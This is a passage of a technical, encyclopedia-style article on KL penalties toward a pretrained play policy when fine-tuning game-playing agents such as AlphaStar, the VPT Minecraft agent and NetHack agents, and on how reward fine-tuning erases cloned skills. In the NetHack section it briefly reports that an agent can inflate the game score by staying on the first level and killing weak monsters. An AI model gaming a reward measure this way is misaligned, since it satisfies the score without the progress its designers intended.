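# KL penalties toward the pretrained policy when fine-tuning embodied agents trained on human play

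## Play policies, reward fine-tuning and KL divergence

A KL penalty toward the pretrained policy is a term added to the training objective of an agent that first learned by imitating people and now learns from a reward. The penalty grows as the agent's choices drift from those the pretrained policy would have made. Researchers use it mostly with embodied agents, which act step by step in a simulated world through a character or a set of units. The main published cases are video games such as StarCraft II, Minecraft and Super Smash Bros. Melee. The penalty is meant to preserve abilities that the agent learned from human play but that have not yet earned it any reward, because fine-tuning without the penalty tends to destroy them.

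### Policies learned from human play

A policy is the function that gives an agent's probability of each action, given what it has observed. In current agents it is a neural network, and the agent acts by sampling from the probabilities the network outputs. The Minecraft agent that Baker, Akkaya and colleagues built at OpenAI, described in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), does this twenty times a second. At each step its network assigns probabilities to 8,461 combinations of key presses and, if the mouse is to move, to 121 possible mouse movements. An action with probability 0.01 will come up about once in a hundred samples, but one with a probability very close to zero will in practice never come up, so no reward can reinforce it.

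Behavioural cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action. For each recorded moment the training loss is

−ln π(a | h)

where π is the policy, h is the history of observations up to that moment and a is the action the person took. If the network gave that action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it gave it 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Training lowers the average over the whole dataset. No reward enters the calculation, and the game does not even have to be running.

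A play policy is a policy pretrained by imitating recorded human play, before any reward is used. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues pretrained AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft II agent, on 971,000 replays from roughly the top fifth of players. These replays store the players' commands, but Minecraft videos do not, so Baker and colleagues first trained a separate network, an inverse dynamics model, to work out which keys the player had pressed at a given moment from the frames before and after it. They trained this model on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of video from the web, and trained the play policy on those labels.

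Cloning copies players' habits along with their skills. People playing Minecraft do nothing in 35% of frames, and early versions of the cloned policy did nothing far more often, frequently in over 95% of frames, until the team removed idle frames from the data. Cloning also reproduces the general skill level of the players in the dataset. Vinyals and colleagues improved their StarCraft II policy by training it further to imitate 16,000 winning games by strong players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96% in one match-up.

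Baker and colleagues use a calculation to show why it helps to start from a policy trained on human play. To collect one log in Minecraft, an agent already facing a tree must choose the attack action 60 times in a row, which takes three seconds. A policy that chooses attack with probability one half at each step does this with probability (1/2)^60, or about one in a billion billion. Their reinforcement learning runs covered more than ten billion frames, and over that many frames such a policy would have less than one chance in ten million of collecting a single log. The figure is an illustration, because an untrained network does not behave exactly like this. But a log is only the first step in the game's long chain of tools. The play policy chops trees unprompted and occasionally makes a crafting table, which takes a proficient person about 970 consecutive actions.

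StarCraft II adds a different difficulty, which Vinyals and colleagues illustrate with a policy that has become good at fighting with ground units. Any clumsy first attempt at using aircraft will make it play worse, so trial and error pushes it back to ground units, and it is very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to use aircraft well. A policy cloned from human play already uses both. *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the game as a research environment, gave early evidence that cloning provides a strong start in this game. A policy cloned from replays of full matches beat all the paper's reinforcement-learning agents at a mini-game about building marines, although those agents had trained on the mini-game itself. AlphaStar's cloned policy, with no reward training, was rated above 84% of human players.

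### Fine-tuning on a reward

A play policy does what players tend to do, whether or not that helps it win. Reward fine-tuning continues training the same network with reinforcement learning. The agent plays for a while, and the system records its observations and actions. A reward function then scores the play. AlphaStar received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, while the reward in Minecraft was a set amount for each useful item, from logs up to a diamond pickaxe. Where nobody can write such a rule, the score can come from a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgments to score behaviour. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to good scores more probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

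Raw scores are a poor guide to which actions deserve the credit, since a player who is far ahead will probably win whatever it does next. Most systems therefore train a value function, which predicts the reward still to come from the current situation. The gap between what the agent got and what the value function predicted is the advantage, written Â. Training pushes up the probability of actions with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest. In symbols, the weights move along the average of

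Â · ∇ ln π(a | h)

where ∇ ln π(a | h) is the direction of change that makes action a more probable. Cloning does not produce a value function, because it involves no reward to predict, so fine-tuning has to begin with an untrained one. Baker and colleagues set its weights to zero at the start, having found that random weights could cause destructive updates to the policy early on.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the usual algorithm for making these adjustments, and most of the agents discussed here use it or a relative of it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to take several training steps on each batch of play without changing the policy abruptly. The method divides an action's new probability by its probability under the policy that collected the batch, and gives no credit for further change once that ratio leaves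 a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a well-scoring action had probability 0.10, for example, raising it above 0.12 earns nothing extra. With this limit, known as clipping, the average score on seven simulated robot tasks was 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. Without any limit, the average was −0.39.

Clipping alone does not keep an agent close to its play policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to change but puts no hard bound on the probability ratio. More importantly, the comparison is always with the policy from the previous round. If ten successive rounds each cut an action's probability to 0.8 of its previous value, every cut is within the clipping range, but the action ends up at about 11% of its original probability. Fine-tuning runs go on for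 hundreds or thousands of rounds.

PPO implementations often include an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. For two actions, it is 0.69 at an even split and 0.33 at 90 to 10. The bonus rewards the policy for staying spread out, so that it keeps trying different actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the common form of the loss, which combines the clipped policy term, the value function's prediction error and an entropy bonus with its own weight. The bonus encourages undirected variety, which is adequate in a small game with frequent rewards but useless when the next reward is 60 correct key presses away.

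### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

with the sum running over all actions a. For each action, take the logarithm of how many times more probable P makes it than Q does, then average those logarithms, weighting each action by its probability under P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it has no upper limit: it becomes infinite if Q rules out an action that P sometimes takes.

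Take an agent with two actions, attack and wait. Let P attack 90% of the time, so P = (0.9, 0.1), and let Q choose evenly, so Q = (0.5, 0.5). Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats

KL(Q‖P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

The two answers differ because the weights differ. P and Q disagree most in relative terms on waiting, by a factor of five. The first calculation weights that disagreement by only 0.1, since waiting is rare under P, and the second weights it by 0.5. Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence depends on which policy comes first, so anyone who uses it as a penalty has to choose an order. It is called the forward KL when the pretrained policy comes first and the reverse KL when the tuned policy does. The choice affects which kinds of drift are penalized most.

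*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) points out a link between KL divergence and the entropy bonus. In the example, Q is the uniform distribution, so KL(P‖Q) equals the largest possible entropy minus the entropy of P: 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37. Maximising entropy is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence from a player who presses buttons at random. An obvious improvement is to replace the random player with one who knows the game.

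### The reference policy and where the method came from

That better player is the reference policy: the frozen policy from which the tuned policy's divergence is penalised, usually a copy of the play policy. "Frozen" means that its weights never change during fine-tuning. This is the difference from PPO's comparison, which moves along with the agent. At each step of the recorded play, the system feeds the same history to both networks, compares the two sets of action probabilities and adds the result to the loss:

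total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + coefficient × KL divergence

The coefficient is the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward objective. At zero, the agent optimizes only the reward objective. With a coefficient of 0.2, a divergence of 0.51 nats adds about 0.10 to the loss. With a very large coefficient, the agent would do little but imitate the pretrained policy. The coefficient is ρ in the Minecraft work and β in most language-model work. However, Schulman and colleagues use β for a penalty on divergence from the previous round's policy, and Schmitt and colleagues use it for the weight of the entropy bonus.

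The method's immediate forerunner is kickstarting, which Schmitt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2018. They trained a student network on a reward while also penalising it for departing from a teacher's action probabilities in the situations the student encountered, and they reduced the penalty over time. The penalty is a cross-entropy, which differs from the forward KL only by the teacher's entropy, and that does not depend on the student's weights. On a suite of 30 three-dimensional tasks, the student scored 56.9 and its small teacher 39.7. The teachers had themselves learned from reward, without human play. A year later, Vinyals and colleagues started AlphaStar from a policy cloned from human play and penalised divergence from that policy throughout reinforcement learning, to help exploration and keep its strategies diverse. For this penalty they cite policy distillation and Actor-Mimic,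 two earlier methods of training one network to match another's action probabilities, rather than kickstarting, which itself drew on policy distillation. In 2022 Baker and colleagues adopted AlphaStar's penalty in place of the entropy bonus, and gave preventing forgetting as their main reason. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) had already listed a number of systems that penalise divergence from a reference policy derived from demonstrations.

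In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) cloned policies for Super Smash Bros. Melee from about 840,000 human replays, refined them with further imitation, and then fine-tuned them with PPO, using a frozen copy of the refined policy as the KL reference. Their loss can include three KL terms, each with its own weight: one for divergence from the policy that collected the latest batch, and two for divergence from the frozen reference, one in each order. The first runs for both model sizes used only the reverse KL to the reference. A second run for the smaller model used all three terms and cut the weight on the reverse KL from 0.1 to 0.003. The smaller model became the stronger of the two, but Janati and colleagues also changed several other settings and ran each configuration only once, so its success cannot be attributed to the penalty.

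## How reward fine-tuning erases skills

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using only the situations the agent has just been in. Early in fine-tuning, most of these come from the opening of the game, because the agent has to get through it before it can reach anything else. But the play policy also learned from recordings of people playing much later parts of the game, and it may know how to act there. Fine-tuning tends to destroy these latent skills, which the policy could perform in the right situation but rarely gets the chance to use.

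Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied this loss in three simulated environments and named it forgetting of pretrained capabilities. They divide a task's states, the situations an agent can face, into two sets. The agent easily reaches the CLOSE states from its starting point and visits them often. It can reach the FAR states only through CLOSE, so it sees few of them until it has learned something in CLOSE. In a game, the first level might be CLOSE and all later levels FAR. Forgetting happens when a policy that performs well on FAR loses that ability while training on CLOSE. This matters even if one cares only about the new task, because that task includes the FAR states.

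### How training in one state changes another

PPO and similar algorithms update the policy using an average over the states the agent visited, so nothing in the update preserves what the policy does in other states. But the same weights produce the action probabilities in every state. When an update changes the weights to improve play on the first level, it also changes the probabilities on the tenth, whether or not that improves play there.

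While the agent is stuck on the first level, a change that harms its play on the tenth doesn't lower its score, so later updates don't correct the damage and it builds up. By the time the agent learns to reach the tenth level, it may no longer know what to do there. It then has to relearn the skill through the slow trial and error that pretraining was supposed to replace.

These side effects can be large. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured them in DQN, an agent that scores each available action and picks the highest. In a typical run on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses "churn" specifically for changes in states outside the training batch. The 10% figure does not carry over directly to a cloned policy, since DQN's choice flips whenever two nearly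 equal scores swap order, but it suggests how widely one update can affect behavior.

Wołczyk and colleagues built a toy task, AppleRetrieval, in which the interference is simple enough to follow by hand. An agent walks right for M steps to fetch an apple and then walks back to the left. Each step in the correct direction earns 1 and each step in the wrong direction costs 1. The agent observes a single number o, which is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its policy has only two parameters, w and b, and it moves right with probability

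σ(w·o + b)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fine-tuning starts from parameters trained only on the way back.

Suppose c is 0.1 and pretraining produced w = −0.4 and b = −4. On the way back, the agent correctly moves left 98% of the time. But b dominates the sum and does not depend on the observation, so the agent also moves left 98% of the time on the way out. Fine-tuning on the way out therefore pushes b up. Once b has reached 2 and w has reached −1, the agent correctly moves right 89% of the time on the way out, but it also moves right 87% of the time on the way back, so it has lost its original skill. If c were 10, pretraining to the same accuracy would give w = −0.4 and b = −0.04, and the agent would move right on the way out 98% of the time without any fine-tuning. In the experiments, forgetting did get worse as c shrank. It also got worse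 when the apple was further away, because the agent then reached the return trip less often.

### The state coverage gap and the imperfect cloning gap

At the start of fine-tuning, an agent can fail to reach the states it handles well for two reasons. In the state coverage gap, the pretrained policy performs well on FAR but never learned how to act on CLOSE, like a robot arm that can pick up and place an object but now has to open a drawer first. In the imperfect cloning gap, the policy learned to act on both but is slightly worse than the player it copied. Small errors accumulate, so it seldom reaches FAR. For instance, an agent with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step survives 500 steps in fewer than 1% of its games. A play policy cloned from complete human games will usually have the second problem, since the recordings include the opening too.

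Wołczyk and colleagues show that both gaps can lead learning astray in a world with only two states, s₀ and s₁. One parameter, θ, controls the whole policy. In s₀ the agent moves to s₁ with probability θ and otherwise stays where it is. In s₁ it stays with probability f, which also depends on θ, and otherwise returns to s₀. Moving to s₁ pays 1, and so does each step of staying there. Staying in s₀ pays r₀, and falling back from s₁ to s₀ pays r₁. Future rewards count for less, by a factor γ = 0.9 per step, so the most an agent can earn is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Starting from s₀, it can expect to earn

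v₀(θ) = [θ + r₀(1 − θ)(1 − γf) + γθr₁(1 − f)] / [(1 − γ)(1 − γf + γθ)]

and fine-tuning moves θ in whichever direction increases this value, until it reaches a peak.

For the state coverage gap, r₀ is 0, r₁ is −1, and the probability of staying in s₁ is f = 2|θ − 0.5|. The pretrained policy has θ = 0 and f = 1, so it would stay in s₁ forever, but it starts in s₀ and never leaves. The ideal policy has θ = 1, where f is also 1, but between these two points f drops to zero and rises again. Fine-tuning raises θ because the agent has to leave s₀ to earn anything, and each increase makes the agent more likely to leave s₁ too. Learning stops at θ = 0.11, where f is 0.78 and the agent earns 2.22 on average. If f had stayed at 1, the value would have kept rising until θ reached 1, and the agent would have earned the full 10.

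For the imperfect cloning gap, r₀ is 0.99, r₁ is 0, and f follows a different formula with a small number ε = 0.05:

f = 1 − εθ/(1 − ε/2) for θ up to 1 − ε/2, and f = 2θ − 1 above that

The perfect policy again has θ = 1 and earns 10. A clone that is off by 0.05, with θ = 0.95, earns about 9.58. There is a dip in the value curve at θ = 0.975, between the clone and the policy it was copying, so fine-tuning moves the clone in the wrong direction. It ends at θ = 0.08, having almost given up going to s₁. The agent earns 9.93 there, which is better than the clone and very close to the best possible score. The example therefore shows that a tiny copying error can send learning away from the original behaviour, but not that the cost is large. (The running text of the appendix swaps the two formulas for f. The figure captions have them the right way round.)

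### NetHack

The main experiment uses NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for each game, so an agent has to learn general habits rather than memorise a route. Wołczyk and colleagues started from a policy that another team had cloned from 115 billion recorded transitions of AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules. Because the recordings didn't come from people, the policy isn't strictly a play policy, but it went through the same kind of training as one cloned from human play.

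The cloned policy scored 5,218, the best result for a neural network at the time. But it rarely left the first level, whereas AutoAscend regularly goes deeper. This is an imperfect cloning gap, where the first level is CLOSE and the rest of the dungeon is FAR. The team first trained the value function alone for 500 million steps, then fine-tuned the policy on the in-game score with a version of PPO.

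Plain fine-tuning reduced the score from 5,218 to 647, which was lower than the 776 reached by an agent trained from scratch. With kickstarting, a KL penalty toward the pretrained policy on the states the agent was visiting, the score rose to 10,588. These are averages over 1,000 games from the last checkpoint of each run. Some of the kickstarted agent's games reached 50,000 points, but many ended near 1,000.

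NetHack's score is an imperfect measure of progress, because an agent can raise it indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026, *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*). This does not appear to explain the kickstarted agent's higher score, since the agent also came first on every other measure that Wołczyk and colleagues report, including dungeon depth and the area of map revealed. Its average depth was still only 2.66 levels, against 1.02 for plain fine-tuning. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, have since claimed a new state of the art on the same scoring task, with agents that learned from reward for 30 billion steps. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, no method has yet made significant progress towards completing the game.

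A low final score could result from a bad strategy learned for the first level rather than from forgetting. To test the agent directly on the FAR states, the team let AutoAscend play until it first entered a chosen level, saved the game, and then handed control to versions of the agent from various points in its training. They used 200 saved games for each of two locations.

On level 4, the plain fine-tuned agent did worse than the protected agents. Performance there improved throughout training with kickstarting and with replay cloning, which applies a KL penalty on stored states from pretraining. EWC, a penalty on changes to the network's weights, helped only for a while. The other location was Sokoban, a side branch where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders into pits. Solving them earns no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that is very useful later. Plain fine-tuning lost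 the skill, as one would expect when other behaviour is rewarded sooner. Kickstarting also struggled to keep it, while replay cloning kept training the agent on it.

At the start of fine-tuning, the agent never reaches Sokoban, so the kickstarting penalty isn't computed on any Sokoban states. Level 4 is less remote, and a kickstarted agent that keeps descending will sometimes reach it. This probably explains why kickstarting protected the agent's Level 4 skill better than its Sokoban skill.

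### Montezuma's Revenge and the robot arm

The other two environments test the state coverage gap. Their pretrained policies learned from reward, on part of the task, with no demonstrations.

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a series of rooms full of traps and rarely earns rewards. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on the part of the game from Room 7 onward, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. For about 20 million steps, plain fine-tuning and fine-tuning with replay cloning earned similar returns. Their returns diverged when the agents began to reach Room 7, where the part of the game covered in pretraining starts.

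In tests that started the agents directly in Room 7, the plain fine-tuned agent's success rate fell considerably while the agent was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover once the agent returned to Room 7, but never got back to the pretrained level. With replay cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed close to that level throughout. Repeating the experiment with different starting rooms for pretraining gave the same pattern, except that replay cloning did not prevent the drop when pretraining began at Room 14.

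In RoboticSequence, a simulated robot arm must complete four jobs in one episode: hammer in a nail, push an object to a target, pull out a peg, and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do the last two jobs perfectly but could not do the first two at all. With plain fine-tuning, the policy lost both skills while it learned to hammer and push, and it ended up no better than a policy trained from scratch. With replay cloning, the policy completed all four jobs in 80% of episodes.

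The team tested the proposed cause by rearranging these jobs. When they moved the two known jobs to the start of the sequence, the forgetting disappeared and plain fine-tuning did as well as the protected methods, or slightly better. When they put more unfamiliar jobs in front of the known ones, the benefit of pretraining shrank. They measured this benefit with a score that is 0 when the agent learns no faster than one trained from scratch, and 1 at best. For pushing an object around a wall, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 with one unfamiliar job in front and 0.00 with four, while replay cloning scored 0.93 and 0.97 in the same two tests. The algorithm and the known skills were the same in each case, so this is good evidence that the agent loses a skill because of the delay before it revisits that skill.

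The skill also fails well before the network has completely forgotten it. After 100,000 steps, the fine-tuned policy still gave high probability to some of the correct actions for pushing around the wall, but its success rate was already zero. Partial forgetting is enough to cause failure because a long sequence of actions fails if any essential part goes wrong. After 500,000 steps, the probabilities of the correct actions had collapsed along the whole sequence. The agent later relearned the task with a different policy from the one it had lost.

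Forgetting can also happen when the old and new tasks are not very different. In another test, the unfamiliar tasks were copies of the known ones with a constant added to every observation. A constant of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused complete forgetting. Each task had its own output layer, so the interference must have occurred in the shared layers. Making the network larger did not reliably help.

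### Visited states and stored states

Kickstarting and replay cloning use the same formula, the forward KL from the pretrained policy π* to the tuned policy π. They differ in the states over which they average it:

kickstarting: average of KL(π*‖π) over states the tuned policy visits

replay cloning: average of KL(π*‖π) over states stored from pretraining

Kickstarting failed so completely in Montezuma's Revenge and RoboticSequence that Wołczyk and colleagues left it out of their graphs. In Montezuma's Revenge, the pretrained policy had never seen Rooms 1 to 6, so its action probabilities there are arbitrary. Kickstarting still pulls the agent toward them, even though the agent has to learn something new in those rooms. It also doesn't directly protect the agent's skill in Room 7, because the agent isn't visiting that room. Replay cloning lets the agent learn the early rooms freely while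 making it rehearse the later ones.

In NetHack, the pretrained policy is a reasonable guide on the first level too, so staying close to it there does little harm and helps the agent reach the deeper levels. However, the two methods differed in the strength of their penalties as well as in the choice of states. The team gave kickstarting a coefficient of 0.5, which halved about every 35,000 training steps, and gave replay cloning a constant coefficient of 2. Kickstarting's higher score may therefore be partly due to its weaker, fading penalty.

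EWC, short for elastic weight consolidation, does not compare action probabilities at all. It penalises changes to the weights themselves, by adding

Σ Fᵢ (θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)²

to the loss, where θ*ᵢ is a weight's pretrained value, θᵢ is its current value and Fᵢ is large if the policy's action probabilities are sensitive to that weight. EWC needs no stored states during fine-tuning and adds little computation. In NetHack it reached 3,976, far above plain fine-tuning but below the 5,218 of the policy it was supposed to protect. It did better in the other two environments, though never as well as replay cloning. In the robot task it often failed when the network had only two hidden layers, possibly because the penalty left so small a network too little freedom to learn.

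The remaining method, episodic memory, keeps old experience in the agent's training data. In the robot task, 10,000 transitions from pretraining permanently filled a tenth of the buffer the agent learned from. The method came second to replay cloning. It works only with algorithms that can learn from old data, which PPO cannot easily do.

| Method | What it uses | NetHack score | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot arm |
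|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | reward only | 647 | loses skill in Room 7, recovers partly | no better than training from scratch |
| Kickstarting | KL on visited states | 10,588 | fails | fails |
| Replay cloning | KL on stored states | 7,610 | best | best, with 80% full success |
| EWC | penalty on weight changes | 3,976 | learns faster than plain fine-tuning but levels off lower | third |
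| Episodic memory | old transitions in the training data | not tested | not tested | second |

Replay cloning requires suitable states from pretraining, which a developer who downloads a finished policy may not have. A small number may be enough. In the robot task, 100 stored examples preserved most of the benefit, although performance on the known jobs dropped further at first. In Montezuma's Revenge, larger stores gave equal or better results. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) found that a small amount of suitable data collected just before fine-tuning can replace the original states and help prevent forgetting.

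Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that all of these methods stop the agent from improving if the pretrained policy plays badly, because they preserve that policy's behaviour. Their experiments also did not include networks with more than a billion weights.

### Forgetting after human play

None of the three environments involved human demonstrations, but earlier evidence from Minecraft did. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (Scheller, Schraner and Vogel, 2020) describes an entry to a competition in which agents had to obtain a diamond within 15 minutes of play time. An agent had to collect or make a series of items on the way, with rewards rising from 1 for the earliest to 128 for one of the last. The organizers allowed only 8 million frames of practice but also supplied recordings of people playing.

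Scheller and colleagues cloned a policy from these recordings, and it scored 10.3 on average. Reinforcement learning then reduced the score to 2.9. The agent completed the early steps more often than before, but it completed the later steps, which were worth far more, much less often. Scheller and colleagues explain that the cloned agent reached the early steps more often, so most updates concerned those steps and overwrote what it had learned about the rest. Wołczyk and colleagues gave the same explanation four years later.

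Researchers have tried to prevent this loss of skills with CLEAR, an existing method for agents that learn a series of tasks. It stores the agent's experience along with the action probabilities it had at the time, and penalises the KL divergence between those probabilities and the current ones. It does something similar for the value function. Like replay cloning, CLEAR penalises change on stored states, but those states come from the agent's own practice instead of the human recordings, and there is no frozen reference policy. CLEAR can therefore protect a skill needed late in a task only if the agent reached the relevant situation during practice, and only in the form the skill had by then.

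CLEAR was one of several changes in the final agent. After the drop to 2.9, reusing stored experience for ordinary training brought the score back to 9.6, and separate networks for the policy and the value function raised it to 15.7, which is the right baseline for judging CLEAR. Adding CLEAR raised the score to 37.5, and late rewards became more frequent. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the gap between 15.7 and 37.5 is large compared with the variation among runs. Human players averaged 1,004.

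The team also tried ignoring every negative advantage, so that training could raise the probability of an action the agent had taken but never directly lower it. Without CLEAR, this raised the score from 15.7 to 27.1. Scheller and colleagues had introduced the change because an inaccurate value function can wrongly mark good actions as bad. Some of the original damage may therefore have come from bad estimates in states the agent was visiting, as well as from neglect of states it was not visiting. Combining this change with CLEAR gave 39.9, barely more than CLEAR alone, so the two seem to prevent much of the same damage.

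### Other explanations for the drop

Later studies differ on how much of the damage the value function causes. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) attributes an early drop in performance to a mismatch between the policy and the value function, which adjust to each other while both are changing rapidly. The agents usually recovered quickly. Adding an imitation term removed the drop but could limit the agent's final performance. Training the value function more often reduced the drop without eliminating it.

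This explanation does not fit the main results of Wołczyk and colleagues well. In NetHack, they trained the value function for 500 million steps before fine-tuning. In the robot task, a mismatch between the two networks should have caused forgetting wherever the known jobs came in the sequence, but none occurred when they came first. A mismatch could still explain short drops in other settings, especially where fine-tuning starts with an untrained value function.

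*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) puts the causes in the opposite order. It examines agents that keep training on an imitation loss during fine-tuning without the original data. They first lose the broad range of behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their internal representations then collapse and their actions become less varied. In one task, wide exploration shrank to small, jittery movements. The value function deteriorates last, apparently because it no longer receives varied data. Switching off the imitation loss prevented the initial narrowing of behaviour. An imitation loss alone therefore does not protect old skills, because an agent without the original data or a frozen copy of its original policy can imitate only its own recent behaviour.

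Anchoring can also fail to fully protect a good starting policy. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) fine-tuned near-optimal policies with several algorithms, including some that preserve the original policy or limit how fast it changes. Performance dropped early on with every algorithm, and it seemed to drop further for policies that started out better. Near-optimal policies have more performance to lose, but the result is a reason not to treat any form of anchoring as a guarantee.

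Evidence from other kinds of agents is mixed. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a central problem for vision-language-action models (robot policies built on models trained on images and text) and cites the collapse of OpenAI's Minecraft agent without a KL penalty as an example. In language models, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) links this to training on the model's own outputs.

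*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) fine-tuned an agent in Minecraft with a reverse KL penalty toward a reference policy. Two of the network's perceptual outputs still worked afterwards, although fine-tuning had not trained them. This is consistent with the penalty preserving unused abilities, but the learned control skills may have kept those outputs working anyway, since the paper suggests that perception and control use the same spatial reasoning.

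*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that a robot navigation policy improved when the researchers removed the KL penalty. They suggest that the penalty had prevented the policy from adjusting to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its pretraining data. But they had frozen the part of the network that processes images and the earlier layers of the part that plans movements. Fine-tuning could change only the last few layers, so most of what the policy had learned was safe from overwriting even without the penalty.

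## How the KL penalty works

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty changes the weights θ of the tuned policy so as to reduce

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + ρ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, π_ref is the reference policy, π_θ is the tuned policy and ρ is the coefficient. Baker and colleagues used this form, with the forward KL, in Minecraft.

### One update

For each update, the system computes the divergence between the two policies in each frame of a batch of recorded play, averages it over the batch, multiplies the average by ρ and adds the result to the loss. It then adjusts the tuned network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total. The reference policy never acts in the game, and the update treats its probabilities as constants.

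The effect is easiest to see at the network's last layer, which gives each action a score. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The forward KL penalty moves the score of action a in proportion to

ρ · [π_ref(a) − π_θ(a)]

This raises the score of any action that the tuned policy now takes less often than the reference policy would, and lowers the score of any action it takes more often. Averaged over the actions the agent might sample, the reward term moves the same score in proportion to

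π_θ(a) · [Q(a) − V]

where Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a, and V is the average of Q over the actions the policy takes. The difference Q(a) − V is the advantage of action a.

Suppose the reference policy attacks 90% of the time and waits 10%, while the tuned policy attacks only 60% of the time. With ρ = 0.2, the penalty pushes the score for attacking up by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and the score for waiting down by the same amount. If waiting is worth 0.5 more than attacking, the reward term pushes each score the opposite way by 0.12. The policy keeps moving towards waiting until it attacks about 34% of the time, where the two pushes cancel. Without the penalty, it would continue until it almost never attacked.

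The penalty has no effect at the first update, when the tuned and pretrained policies are identical, and begins to act only as the tuned policy drifts. In each recorded frame, it applies to every action, including those the agent did not take, whereas the reward term uses only the actions the agent sampled. But the penalty applies only to frames in the batch, so it can fail to preserve skills needed in states the agent no longer reaches.

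### Clipping and the sleep phase

The Minecraft agent's training included two other restraints on the policy, but neither holds it near the play policy. One of them, PPO's clipping, limits change from the policy that collected the batch. It sets a sample's gradient to zero once the probability ratio w, the action's new probability divided by its old one, has left the permitted band in the direction the advantage favours. A KL penalty works more gradually. *KLip-PPO* (2026) shows that a penalty toward the batch's policy never removes a sample from the update, but changes its effective advantage from Â to Â + β/w, where β is the penalty's weight. The added term pushes the action's probability up, and it grows as the action becomes less likely. With β = 0.2, it is 0.4 for an action whose probability has halved and 0.1 for one whose probability has doubled.

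The second restraint comes from phasic policy gradient, the variant of PPO that Baker and colleagues used, which alternates between a wake phase and a sleep phase. In the wake phase, it trains the policy and the value function as in PPO, but uses each sample at most once. In the sleep phase, it trains the value function further on the same data, reusing each sample up to six times. The policy and the value function share most of their network, so this extra training could also change the policy. To prevent that, a KL term penalises divergence from the policy from just before the sleep phase.

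| Restraint | Policy it compares with | When that policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | the one that collected the batch | every round |
| Sleep-phase KL | the one from just before the sleep phase | every sleep phase |
| KL penalty toward the play policy | the frozen play policy | never |

The first two limit how fast the policy changes, and only the third limits how far it can go in total.

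### What each direction of KL allows

The choice between forward and reverse KL affects where the policy ends up. To see how, take a single situation, hold the value Q of each action fixed, and ask which probabilities give the best trade-off between value and penalty. For the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), with coefficient β, the answer is

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on training language models, calls this the "reward-tilted reference": take the reference policy's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, and rescale.

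For the forward KL, the answer is

π(a) = ρ · π_ref(a) / (λ − Q(a))

where λ is larger than every Q(a) and again makes the probabilities sum to one. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, derived this form while studying AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. They showed that the share of its search that AlphaZero gives to each move approximates this solution. (They call this direction the "reversed" KL, so the names in papers are not a reliable guide to the formula.)

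The forward result also follows from the two pushes on an action's score. They cancel when

π(a) · [Q(a) − V] = ρ · [π(a) − π_ref(a)]

and solving for π(a) gives the formula above with λ = V + ρ. Rearranged, it becomes

Q(a) + ρ · π_ref(a)/π(a) = λ

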